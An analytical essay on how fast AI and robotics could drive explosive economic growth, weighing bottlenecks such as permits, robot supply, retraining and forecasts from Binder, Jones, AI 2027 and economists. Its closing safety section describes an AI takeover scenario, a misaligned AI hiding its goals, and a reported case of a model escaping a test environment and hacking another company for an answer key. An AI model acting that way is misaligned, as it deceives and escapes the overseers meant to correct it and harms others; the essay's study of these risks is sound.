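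The eventual growth rate is just as sensitive. It depends on Φ, which measures how strongly the feedback loop reinforces itself. If the population grows at rate n, long-run growth is Φn/(1 − Φ). The slow case has a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9%, and growth would explode if Φ were above one. Even the slow case ends in growth faster than any large economy has sustained, but takes more than a century to get there.

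### What the past can show about general-purpose machines

Jones's main historical argument is that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, engines, antibiotics and computers arrived. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's journal article by the journal's managing editor, adds that organisations and politics may be among the slowest links.

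This is good evidence that even enormous improvements in some tasks do little for total output. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that unlimited free software would raise GDP by no more than about 2%, and that unlimited free cognitive labour, which they value at a third of GDP, would raise it by about 19%. But every technology in the historical record left many tasks to people, whereas AGI with capable robots would take over those tasks too.

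Jones accepts that growth would accelerate once machines had taken over most of the weak links, so the disagreement is about when that would happen. In the March version, the forecast for the next 75 years looks the same whether 3% of tasks stay human forever or none do. The forecast of slow growth therefore depends on machines continuing to take over tasks at roughly the past rate, not on any task being permanently beyond them.

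Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes this point. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general-purpose labour by about 2030, and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones's slow case implies that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later, and the blogger thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of the gap between their forecasts. Figure's 56% success rate on household chores suggests that 2030 is early for robots that can do most manual work, but it does not support extrapolating the rate of automation from an era when engineers had to program each machine for each task.

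### Moving workers to the remaining tasks

The 19% estimate for cognitive labour is based on the assumption that displaced office workers stay idle. Binder replies that they would move to the tasks machines cannot do. If machines could do all but one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold without more workers.

Binder's limit of 20 assumes no substitution, so the whole gain comes from 20 times as many people doing the scarce task. The 20 in the elasticity table comes entirely from substituting other things for the human tasks, which are assumed to produce no more than before. The two limits are equal only because the example uses an elasticity of 0.5.

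If both effects operate, they multiply. With an elasticity of 0.3, substitution raises output 3.6 times and moving workers raises it another 20, for a total of about 72. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the combined formula for AI research. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, research capacity can never exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the human labour available, however much computing a laboratory adds. More capable AI raises this ceiling by increasing α, while more efficient AI only brings the laboratory closer to it.

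Binder's limit caps how far output could grow, but it doesn't account for how fast people could move into the scarce task. If output doubled every year in fixed proportions, the number of people doing that task would also have to double every year, from 5% of the workforce to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. In a labour force of 165 million, roughly America's, that means training 8 million people in the first year and 66 million in the fourth. An apprentice electrician usually trains for four or five years. If the trained workforce grew by only 20% a year, output would also grow by 20% a year and double in just under four years.

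AI instruction would shorten the training, although beginners with chatbots learned laboratory procedures no more reliably than beginners with only the internet. Employers could also split a skilled job so that beginners or robots did the easy parts. A robot could carry the tools, open the casing and clean the part, so that the technician only had to do the repair. The existing experts would then get much more work done than Binder's calculation assumes.

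Location is a separate obstacle. Many displaced workers would be in offices in rich cities, while the jobs short of workers would be in mines and refineries and on building sites, often in other countries. Very high wages would persuade some people to move, but immigration rules would stop others. China would have an advantage because it already has a large industrial workforce and the industries that would need it.

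Binder adds that somebody will probably have automated the last tasks by the time output has grown 20-fold. That gives engineers a little over four years if output doubles every year, and nearly nine if it doubles every two years. The claim is plausible for tasks that people do only because nobody has yet built a suitable machine, such as many repairs, but much less plausible for tasks that the law reserves for people.

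### Whether the hard tasks are in heavy industry

Jones and Tonetti give five examples of tasks that people may keep for decades: calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Only the rewiring is the kind of physical work an industrial explosion needs, and a new factory, unlike an old building, could have wiring designed for robots to work on.

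Binder replies that a self-expanding economy needs very little care or teaching. Those services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, a pattern economists call cost disease, but this would not stop factories from multiplying.

The reply is right about physical quantities such as tonnes of steel and numbers of robots, but Jones and Tonetti forecast income. If people spent most of their money on human services, measured GDP could grow slowly while machine output doubled every year or two. Military power would grow with machine output, but the cost of a hospital stay would still depend on nurses' wages. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the difference between the two camps' forecasts largely to weak links, but part of it arises because one camp forecasts physical output and the other forecasts income.

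In heavy industry, the clearest physical weak link is repair work in cramped spaces. Maintenance and repair together make up about 6% of the labour in Binder's self-expanding economy. Other tasks stay human because someone has to be accountable for the result, such as an engineer who signs off a pressure vessel or an inspector who approves a grid connection. AI could do the calculations, but as long as the law requires a qualified person to check them, output is limited by the number of such people and how fast they can properly review the work.

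### Permits and regulated industries

Binder's faster estimates, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, assume that AI removes permit delays. Waiting for a permit costs less than building slowly, because the owner has not yet committed the steel and concrete. A company that expected to double its number of plants every year could apply years in advance, so permits need not slow an economy that is already growing quickly.

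Regulatory delays would slow the start much more. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, found that federal environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. Most factories do not need one, but many mines, pipelines and transmission lines do. If the first large power projects waited that long, the first doubling would take roughly twice the four to five years Binder estimates.

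The number of approvals could also limit growth for longer. An economy that doubles every year would need twice as many permits each year. If planning offices could approve only 10% more projects annually, construction that needed approval could grow by only 10% a year, even if machines could build faster. AI could draft and check applications in minutes, but public hearings and comment periods last as long as the law requires. Governments can change these laws quickly when they want to, as several did in wartime. The delay therefore depends on political will, which is harder to forecast than physical delays such as the time concrete takes to harden.

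The economist Eli Dourado made a broader version of this argument in *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023). He pointed out that productivity has stagnated in some of the largest parts of the economy, including housing, energy, transport and health care. Rules often hold these sectors back more than a lack of ideas does, so cheaper designs would help little if nobody could get permission to build them.

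A self-copying industrial base depends heavily on energy and construction, but not on health care or most housing. Construction is about a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and electricity is the slowest sector in his model of the conversion. Dourado's argument therefore applies to two of the industries that matter most. It is weaker for machinery and electronics, because companies can expand those industries inside existing industrial zones with fewer approvals.

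### Liability and public resistance

Safety rules slow the adoption of machines that work near people. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading slowly more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a 2005 race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A carmaker is liable for crashes, so it has to show that its system is safe in rare situations, and data on those situations takes a long time to collect. The same applies to the maker of a robot that works beside a bricklayer.

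Liability for injuries is much less of a problem in a factory without people, because a robot that drops a casting there injures nobody. This would push companies towards fully automated sites over mixed ones. Liability would slow automation most in the early years, when robots and people would still share workplaces, and would remain a problem in construction on occupied sites and in work on live power lines.

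Voters can also reject data centres. In November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict them. They sided against the industry in nearly all of these, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which reports a count by CNBC. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

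These votes show that resistance to AI's physical infrastructure is already strong enough to win elections. Resistance is weaker nationally than the results suggest, since measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents have organised, and developers can still build elsewhere. But the complaint behind the votes would apply equally to an automated factory. A plant run by robots would bring the noise and lorries of a traditional plant but few of its thousands of jobs, so towns would have less reason to accept it unless the owner paid them directly.

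### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and adoption, which is only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine could have its own motor.

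Binder replies that slow diffusion can only delay an industrial explosion. He points out that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. He expects AI workers to enter the economy more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like a new kind of vehicle, since an employer can hire a good mechanic without redesigning the factory. He also considers a few years of diffusion negligible next to the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

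The comparison with AGI's arrival date does not help estimate takeoff speed, which concerns what happens after that date. A five-year delay matters a great deal when the question is whether the world transforms in two years or ten. The adoption figures are also weaker than they look. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they note that this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

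Binder's comparison with skilled labourers is more convincing, at least for new companies. McElheran and her colleagues found that productivity dipped after factories adopted AI, but mostly in plants at least 25 years old. An entrepreneur who builds a new automated plant has no old routines to replace, and in an economy that doubles every year or two, most plants are new. Slow adoption would therefore matter mainly in the first few years, when new plants would still depend on old ones for steel, gears and transformers.

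### Whether competition makes restraint unstable

Binder argues that some jurisdiction will always allow automation despite all of these barriers. If one American state bans robots, factories will move to a neighboring state. If the United States forgoes them, China will end up with a far larger industrial base, and if both countries forgo them, they will still have to stop every other country from using them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, likewise think that regulation could prevent explosive growth but would generally need lasting global coordination.

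Countries that restrict automation would eventually be under enormous pressure to loosen their rules. After four annual doublings, a country would have about 15 times the physical output of a rival that started out equal and grew by 2% a year. Countries do tolerate much smaller disadvantages than this for a long time. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 while neighbouring France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power, and the cost to Germany was not large enough to force a reversal.

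An economy that allowed rapid automation would not look very different from others in its first year or two, because the automated sector would still be small compared with the rest of the economy. A government could keep its restrictions through those years without falling visibly behind. Intelligence agencies and investors might see what was coming, but voters would be weighing lost jobs and new pylons against a gain that had barely appeared.

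Binder also says that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. That may be true of a mature one, which would make all its own inputs. The first automated economies would need advanced chips, which depend on one Dutch company's machines, and gears and magnets, which come mainly from a few Asian suppliers. A small group of governments could therefore slow the early stages without worldwide agreement, and the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. These governments' control would weaken over perhaps a decade as other countries built substitutes.

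Moving to a neighbouring jurisdiction works better for some projects than for others. A data centre developer needs only one willing town, and found one in Harwood. A transmission line needs approval from every county along its route, and a copper mine has to be where the copper is. Rivalry can also lead to caution. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* forecasts that a geopolitical race would raise investment sharply, but notes that fear of catastrophe could lower it.

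Competition therefore makes a permanent worldwide halt unlikely, but it does little to rule out a delay of several years. A delay is most likely in democracies where many local bodies can each block a project. China would probably face less delay, and it already dominates the supply of robots.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections

In July 2023, when robots could do little outside a laboratory, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth. They defined explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous maximum by 30%. They judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

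One of their positive arguments was a simple calculation. If AI workers can replace people in every job, the economy eventually grows by more than 30% a year provided that an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimated the cost at about $15,000 from the price of chips in 2023 and a guess at the computing power of a human brain, so investing 20% of output would be enough. This leaves out robot bodies. If every AI worker also needed a $30,000 robot, the required investment would rise to 43% of output, slightly more than China invests. One robot working day and night could serve several workers' jobs, though, and many jobs need no robot, so the true figure is probably lower.

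The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises this review and earlier work by Davidson for relying on models in which output rises in proportion to capital, with no diminishing returns. The criticism is fair if a weak link remains, meaning some necessary input that cannot be made in a factory. Otherwise, constant returns to scale are a reasonable assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that growth accelerates even if doubling capital multiplies output by only 1.6, as long as research keeps improving technology.

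Several of the objections have changed since 2023.

| Objection | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulation could hold growth back | Still strong, especially for energy and construction in the first years |
| Bottlenecks in production would remain | Still strong for repair and sign-off; moving workers would ease the rest |
| Automation would be too slow | Much weaker for work on computers, still serious for manual work |
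| Physical limits would stop growth early | Weaker: Binder's estimates allow several doublings |
| People would prefer human-made goods and services | Relevant to GDP, but hardly to the output of machines |
| AI would be too hard to align with its users' goals | Unresolved; owners who do not trust AI would keep people in charge of it |

Erdil and Besiroglu complained that many sceptics never said how much a given bottleneck would slow growth. Binder has since used input-output tables to estimate this for energy, metals and construction time. There is still no comparable estimate for regulation, because nobody can calculate how long voters and officials will refuse to allow automation.

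## What the bottlenecks imply for takeoff speed

In Binder's model, physical output first doubles within about two and a half to seven years after machines can do every job in production. It is much less clear how long after AGI arrives machines could do all those jobs, and how much work the law would still reserve for people. Plausible guesses about these delays range from zero to more than a decade, so the delays matter more for takeoff speed than copper, energy or construction time.

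### Three paths to the first doubling

The paths below start in the year when AI can do essentially all remote work at a competitive cost. They measure physical output by electricity output, as Binder does. Electricity output is harder to increase than output of manufactured goods, because AI-directed workers could get more goods out of existing factories but not much more power out of existing power stations. Counting manufactured goods instead might bring the first doubling forward by a year or two.

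| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots can do most physical work | When AGI arrives | Year 2 | Year 8 |
| Robot supply | Already growing quickly; people fill gaps | Rapid growth starts in year 2 | Little growth before year 8 |
| Average construction lag | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Most that the economy can invest | 50% of output | 30% of output | 30% of output |
| Human tasks and permits | People move quickly into remaining tasks; governments waive permits | People keep repairs and sign-off; permits cost a year | Law reserves many tasks; permits cost two years |
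| **First doubling** | **Year 4** | **Year 7** | **Year 17** |
| Size of economy in year 10 | About 20 times | Nearly 4 times | Less than twice |

Converting the economy takes 3.7 years on the fast path, 5.3 on the middle path and 6.7 on the slow path. These figures come from *The AI Industrial Explosion* and assume that machines run around the clock. The waits for robots and permits are estimates based on judgement. On the middle path, the delays add up to 8.3 years, but AI-directed crews might save about a year by building power stations and machine-tool plants before the robots are ready.

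The fast path would be unlikely if AGI arrived in 2027, because so few humanoids were doing industrial work in 2026. The fast path requires either that robot makers and their suppliers expand before AGI arrives, or that people directed by AI do most of the physical work at first.

Growth could also be slower than on any of these paths. If a few essential tasks still required people, and the number of people able to do them grew by only 3% a year, output would take about 23 years to double.

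### Delays that overlap

Adding up every possible delay would overestimate the total, because many would overlap. Suppose robots take two years to become reliable and the first large power projects need four and a half years of environmental review. If companies apply for permits as soon as AGI arrives, only two and a half years of review remain when the robots are ready. Machinery and metals plants can expand during that time.

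Robot production also overlaps with the conversion of the rest of the economy. Binder's model needs roughly as many robots in the early years as Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could produce after a surge in demand. Robot supply therefore adds little to the total time unless the surge starts late.

Gains can also overlap. AI-directed workers would raise output partly by adding night shifts, but Binder's faster estimates are already based on machines running all night, so multiplying the two gains would count those hours twice.

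Some delays do add up, because one step has to finish before the next begins. Gear makers will not build large plants until robot makers place large orders, and robot makers will not place them until the robots work. Investors could shorten the delay by paying for gear plants early, but they would lose a lot of money if the robots then took another five years to work.

### What matters most

The table shows how far each assumption moves the first doubling when the others stay fixed.

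| Assumption | Range | Effect on first doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for capable robots | None to 8 years | 8 years |
| Permits for large power projects | None to 4.5 years | Up to 4.5 years |
| Average construction lag | 0.3 to 1 year | 2 years |
| Machine use | Round the clock or as now | 2 years |
| Most that the economy can invest | 50% or 30% of output | 1 year |
| Cost of robots and computing | Free or Binder's central estimate | 0.2 years |

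The wait for capable robots has the largest effect on takeoff speed, and the evidence on it is among the weakest. Binder thinks AGI could control robots from the start, while Brooks expects even minimally dexterous humanoids to need more than ten years to become profitable. The wait ends when robots can do most factory and construction work, since people directed by AI could do the hardest repairs.

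Tasks that still need people are unlikely to delay the first doubling of output unless the law stops workers from moving into them. Doubling output in five years would require the number of people doing those tasks to grow by about 15% a year, which is demanding but achievable for a group that starts at 5% of the workforce. These tasks would become a tighter limit after three or four doublings.

### Published forecasts on the same scale

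The fastest detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, AI surpasses people at all tasks during 2027. The American and Chinese governments then waive red tape in special economic zones, where AI instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. The scenario doesn't date the first doubling of world output, but it must come by about 2029, two years after AGI, because the robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030.

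That is half the time of the fast path above, mainly because *AI 2027* has superintelligent AI converting factories about five times faster than countries did in the Second World War. *AI 2027* cites, with caution, how quickly Elon Musk's company built its first Memphis data centre. This is weak evidence for the speed of factory conversion, because the company used an existing building and portable turbines.

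*AI 2027* also uses the weight of a car plant to estimate how fast a robot economy could copy itself. Scaling from the Empire State Building, it puts Tesla's Shanghai factory at well under a million tonnes. The factory makes about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year, so it produces its own weight in less than a year. But this leaves out the steelworks, mines and power stations that supply the plant. Binder's estimate is better evidence because his input-output tables include these suppliers, and it gives a similar doubling time of about a year.

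The AI Futures Project has since changed its dates. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. In mid-2026, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The project's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. Even in that scenario, output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments cap growth at one doubling a year.

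Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought also expect very fast growth, but they give no date for the first doubling. If AI-directed workers could raise output about tenfold, they would produce the first three doublings before autonomous factories contributed much.

Economists' forecasts are far lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, run from October 2025 to February 2026. The median economist expected US growth of about 2.5% a year. The economists gave a 14% chance that, by 2030, robots will be able to do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people and factories will be able to run autonomously. Their median growth forecast in that case was only 3.5% a year.

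Other forecasts concern less capable AI or a shorter period. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the automation of cognitive work up to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* finds that AI agents acting on their own would add an average of 3.8 points a year more than AI used as a tool. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* mentions a forecast of 10% growth a year by 2035, and jokes that economists will find it insanely high and AI researchers insanely low.

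| Forecast | What AI can do | Growth | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Everything, far better than people | First doubling within about two years of AGI | Physical output |
| Forethought | All cognitive work, then physical work | About tenfold from AI-directed workers, then doubling in about a year and eventually in weeks | Physical output |
| Binder | All remote work and control of robots | First doubling in about four years, second in two more | Electricity |
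| Epoch AI speaker | Not specified | 10% a year by 2035 (doubling in 7 years) | GDP |
| Economists, rapid progress | Nearly all industrial tasks | 3.5% a year (doubling in 20 years) | US GDP |
| Economists, overall | Whatever they expect | 2.5% a year (doubling in 28 years) | US GDP |

Much of this range exists because the sources address different questions. Korinek and colleagues ask what AI will do to the economy by 2030, while Binder asks what would happen after machines could do all the work. The economists' rapid scenario includes autonomous factories, so it is the clearest case of disagreement about nearly the same question.

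The economists justified their forecasts partly by citing slow adoption, limited energy and chips, and the years it takes to build power plants and robotic factories. These are good reasons to expect slow growth in 2030, but they do not explain why growth would still be 3.5% in 2050, after 20 years in which factories could copy themselves. The economists also expected 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 in this scenario, so they probably imagined machines that help most workers rather than replace them. Their growth forecast may also be lower partly because it is for GDP rather than physical output. Still, their range for growth in 2050 was wide, from 1% to 7%.

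### Fast software and slow factories

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as scarce chips, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build factories. If both are tight, takeoff lasts decades, as AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, and the proceeds fund further improvement. *AI 2027* rejects the limit on AI progress because better researchers can get more out of the same chips. AI would then pass human experts within months, while factories would take years to change.

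In that case, ordinary economic statistics would show little at first. On the middle path, electricity output would be about the same in year 2 as when AGI arrived, even if AI research had advanced by several years' worth of normal progress. Binder expects the early signs to be rising prices for machinery and construction work as investors compete for them, and perhaps more factory workers.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the gap could be even wider. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that an extraordinarily intelligent system in a data centre might lack the skills to transform the economy immediately. Kokotajlo expects a much smaller gap. He told Luisa Rodriguez that superintelligent systems would pour resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months. Factory construction times fit Ord's view better, unless AI can speed up physical work far more than anyone has yet shown.

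A more gradual takeoff is also possible. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, expanding either computing or other capital quickly is expensive. AI and the physical economy grow together in the model because better AI depends on more computing as well as better software. 80,000 Hours uses *GATE* as its example of the view that the change will take five to twenty years.

### How new chips and power speed up AI research

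Factories can speed up AI research by making more chips and power stations, but a software-only intelligence explosion would not need this help to begin. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Davidson that such an explosion would most likely produce about three years of AI progress in one year. In recent years, better algorithms have let the same chips run about three times as many AI workers each year. At that rate, three years of progress would turn 10 million AI workers into 270 million on the same chips. Doubling the number of chips would raise that to 540 million, so in such a year software would contribute far more than new hardware.

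Physical bottlenecks would matter more once the easy software gains ran out. AI researchers need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them, and large experiments could leave many of them waiting for chips. Research would then speed up mainly as fast as the supply of computing power grew.

The evidence that more chips would help is strong. 80,000 Hours reports that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. It puts the gain from each doubling of investment at about fivefold, but its own figures imply about 27-fold. A rush of investment would probably achieve less, because those gains also took four decades of research.

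A new chip plant (fab) takes around three years to build, too long to affect a software explosion that lasted three to twelve months. If robots became capable in year 2 and sped up construction somewhat, the first fabs they built might still not open until year 4 or 5. Until then, extra computing power would come from fabs that people had already planned and from existing fabs that switched to AI chips. AI chip production is already doubling roughly every year, so research could keep speeding up before any industrial explosion.

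This makes a pause in AI research harder to maintain. If countries agreed to stop an intelligence explosion but kept building data centres, computing power would accumulate during the pause. Kokotajlo estimates that if the race restarted later, it might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when it stopped, and so would go faster. For this reason, *AI 2040* proposes that the United States and China be able to destroy the data centres built after the deal if it collapses.

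### What a two-year lead is worth

If output doubles every year, a two-year lead gives the leader four times the follower's output, but not at the start. Suppose two equal countries each invest 13% of their output in an automated sector that grows at 0.6 a year, and one starts two years earlier. The table compares their total productive capital, counting each country's original economy as 1.

| Years since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
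|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.72 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The ratio would eventually reach about 3.3, or 4 if the automated sector doubled every year. The follower would therefore have several years to catch up, negotiate or attack before it faced overwhelming industrial superiority. Military power could shift sooner if the leader used its automated factories mainly for weapons, because its automated sector would be more than four times as large as the follower's in year 4.

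Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a country with twice its rival's GDP could have the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead. An economy growing at about 2.3% a year takes 30 years to double, which may be the source of the figure. But a country that doubles its GDP by copying existing factories does not gain 30 years of inventions. The comparison holds only if the extra output also pays for faster research.

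Some weapons could give a country a decisive advantage over a rival even if its economy were no larger. *AI 2027* imagines that a few thousand undersea drones could follow an enemy's nuclear submarines and threaten its ability to retaliate. Unless such a weapon worked, nuclear weapons would remain a strong deterrent, even against a much richer country.

The country that leads in AI might not lead in industry. Forethought's podcast raises the possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one, because it could move people and resources by order. China also makes most of the world's humanoid robots. If China reached AGI a year after the United States but took two years less to convert its economy, it would double its output a year earlier.

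Automation could also shift power within countries. Binder argues that governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got its revenue and its army from machines would have less reason to listen. On the slow path, people would keep that bargaining power for more than a decade after AGI, giving them time to secure legal protections or a share in the machines.

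### How much time slow factories give for safety

The safety case for slow physical growth is that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would depend on people for longer. Power stations, mines and chip plants would still need human workers, so an AI that got rid of people would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the AI waits until mid-2030 to attack, after robots have taken over the work that keeps it running. Forethought similarly warns that a faster industrial explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner.

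This dependence would delay only the dangers that require new machines, and hacking doesn't require any. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. A more capable system could interfere with power grids, or take control of some of the drones and industrial robots that already exist.

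An AI could also get people to act for it by hiring them, as Andon Labs' shop agent did, or by persuading officials to give it more authority. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains influence mainly because governments and companies find its advice useful and almost always accept it. By the time robots are plentiful in the scenario, few people can refuse it anything.

Slow factories also would not make AI software easier to align. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough to align AI, because researchers might have to stop several times and retrain systems that had turned out badly. A misaligned system might also hide its goals, leaving researchers unaware that it needed correcting. If AI research continued at full speed, superintelligence could arrive in year 1 on both the slow and fast paths. Extra years before machines could replace human workers would help only if researchers could identify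 such a system's goals and people still had the authority to shut it down.
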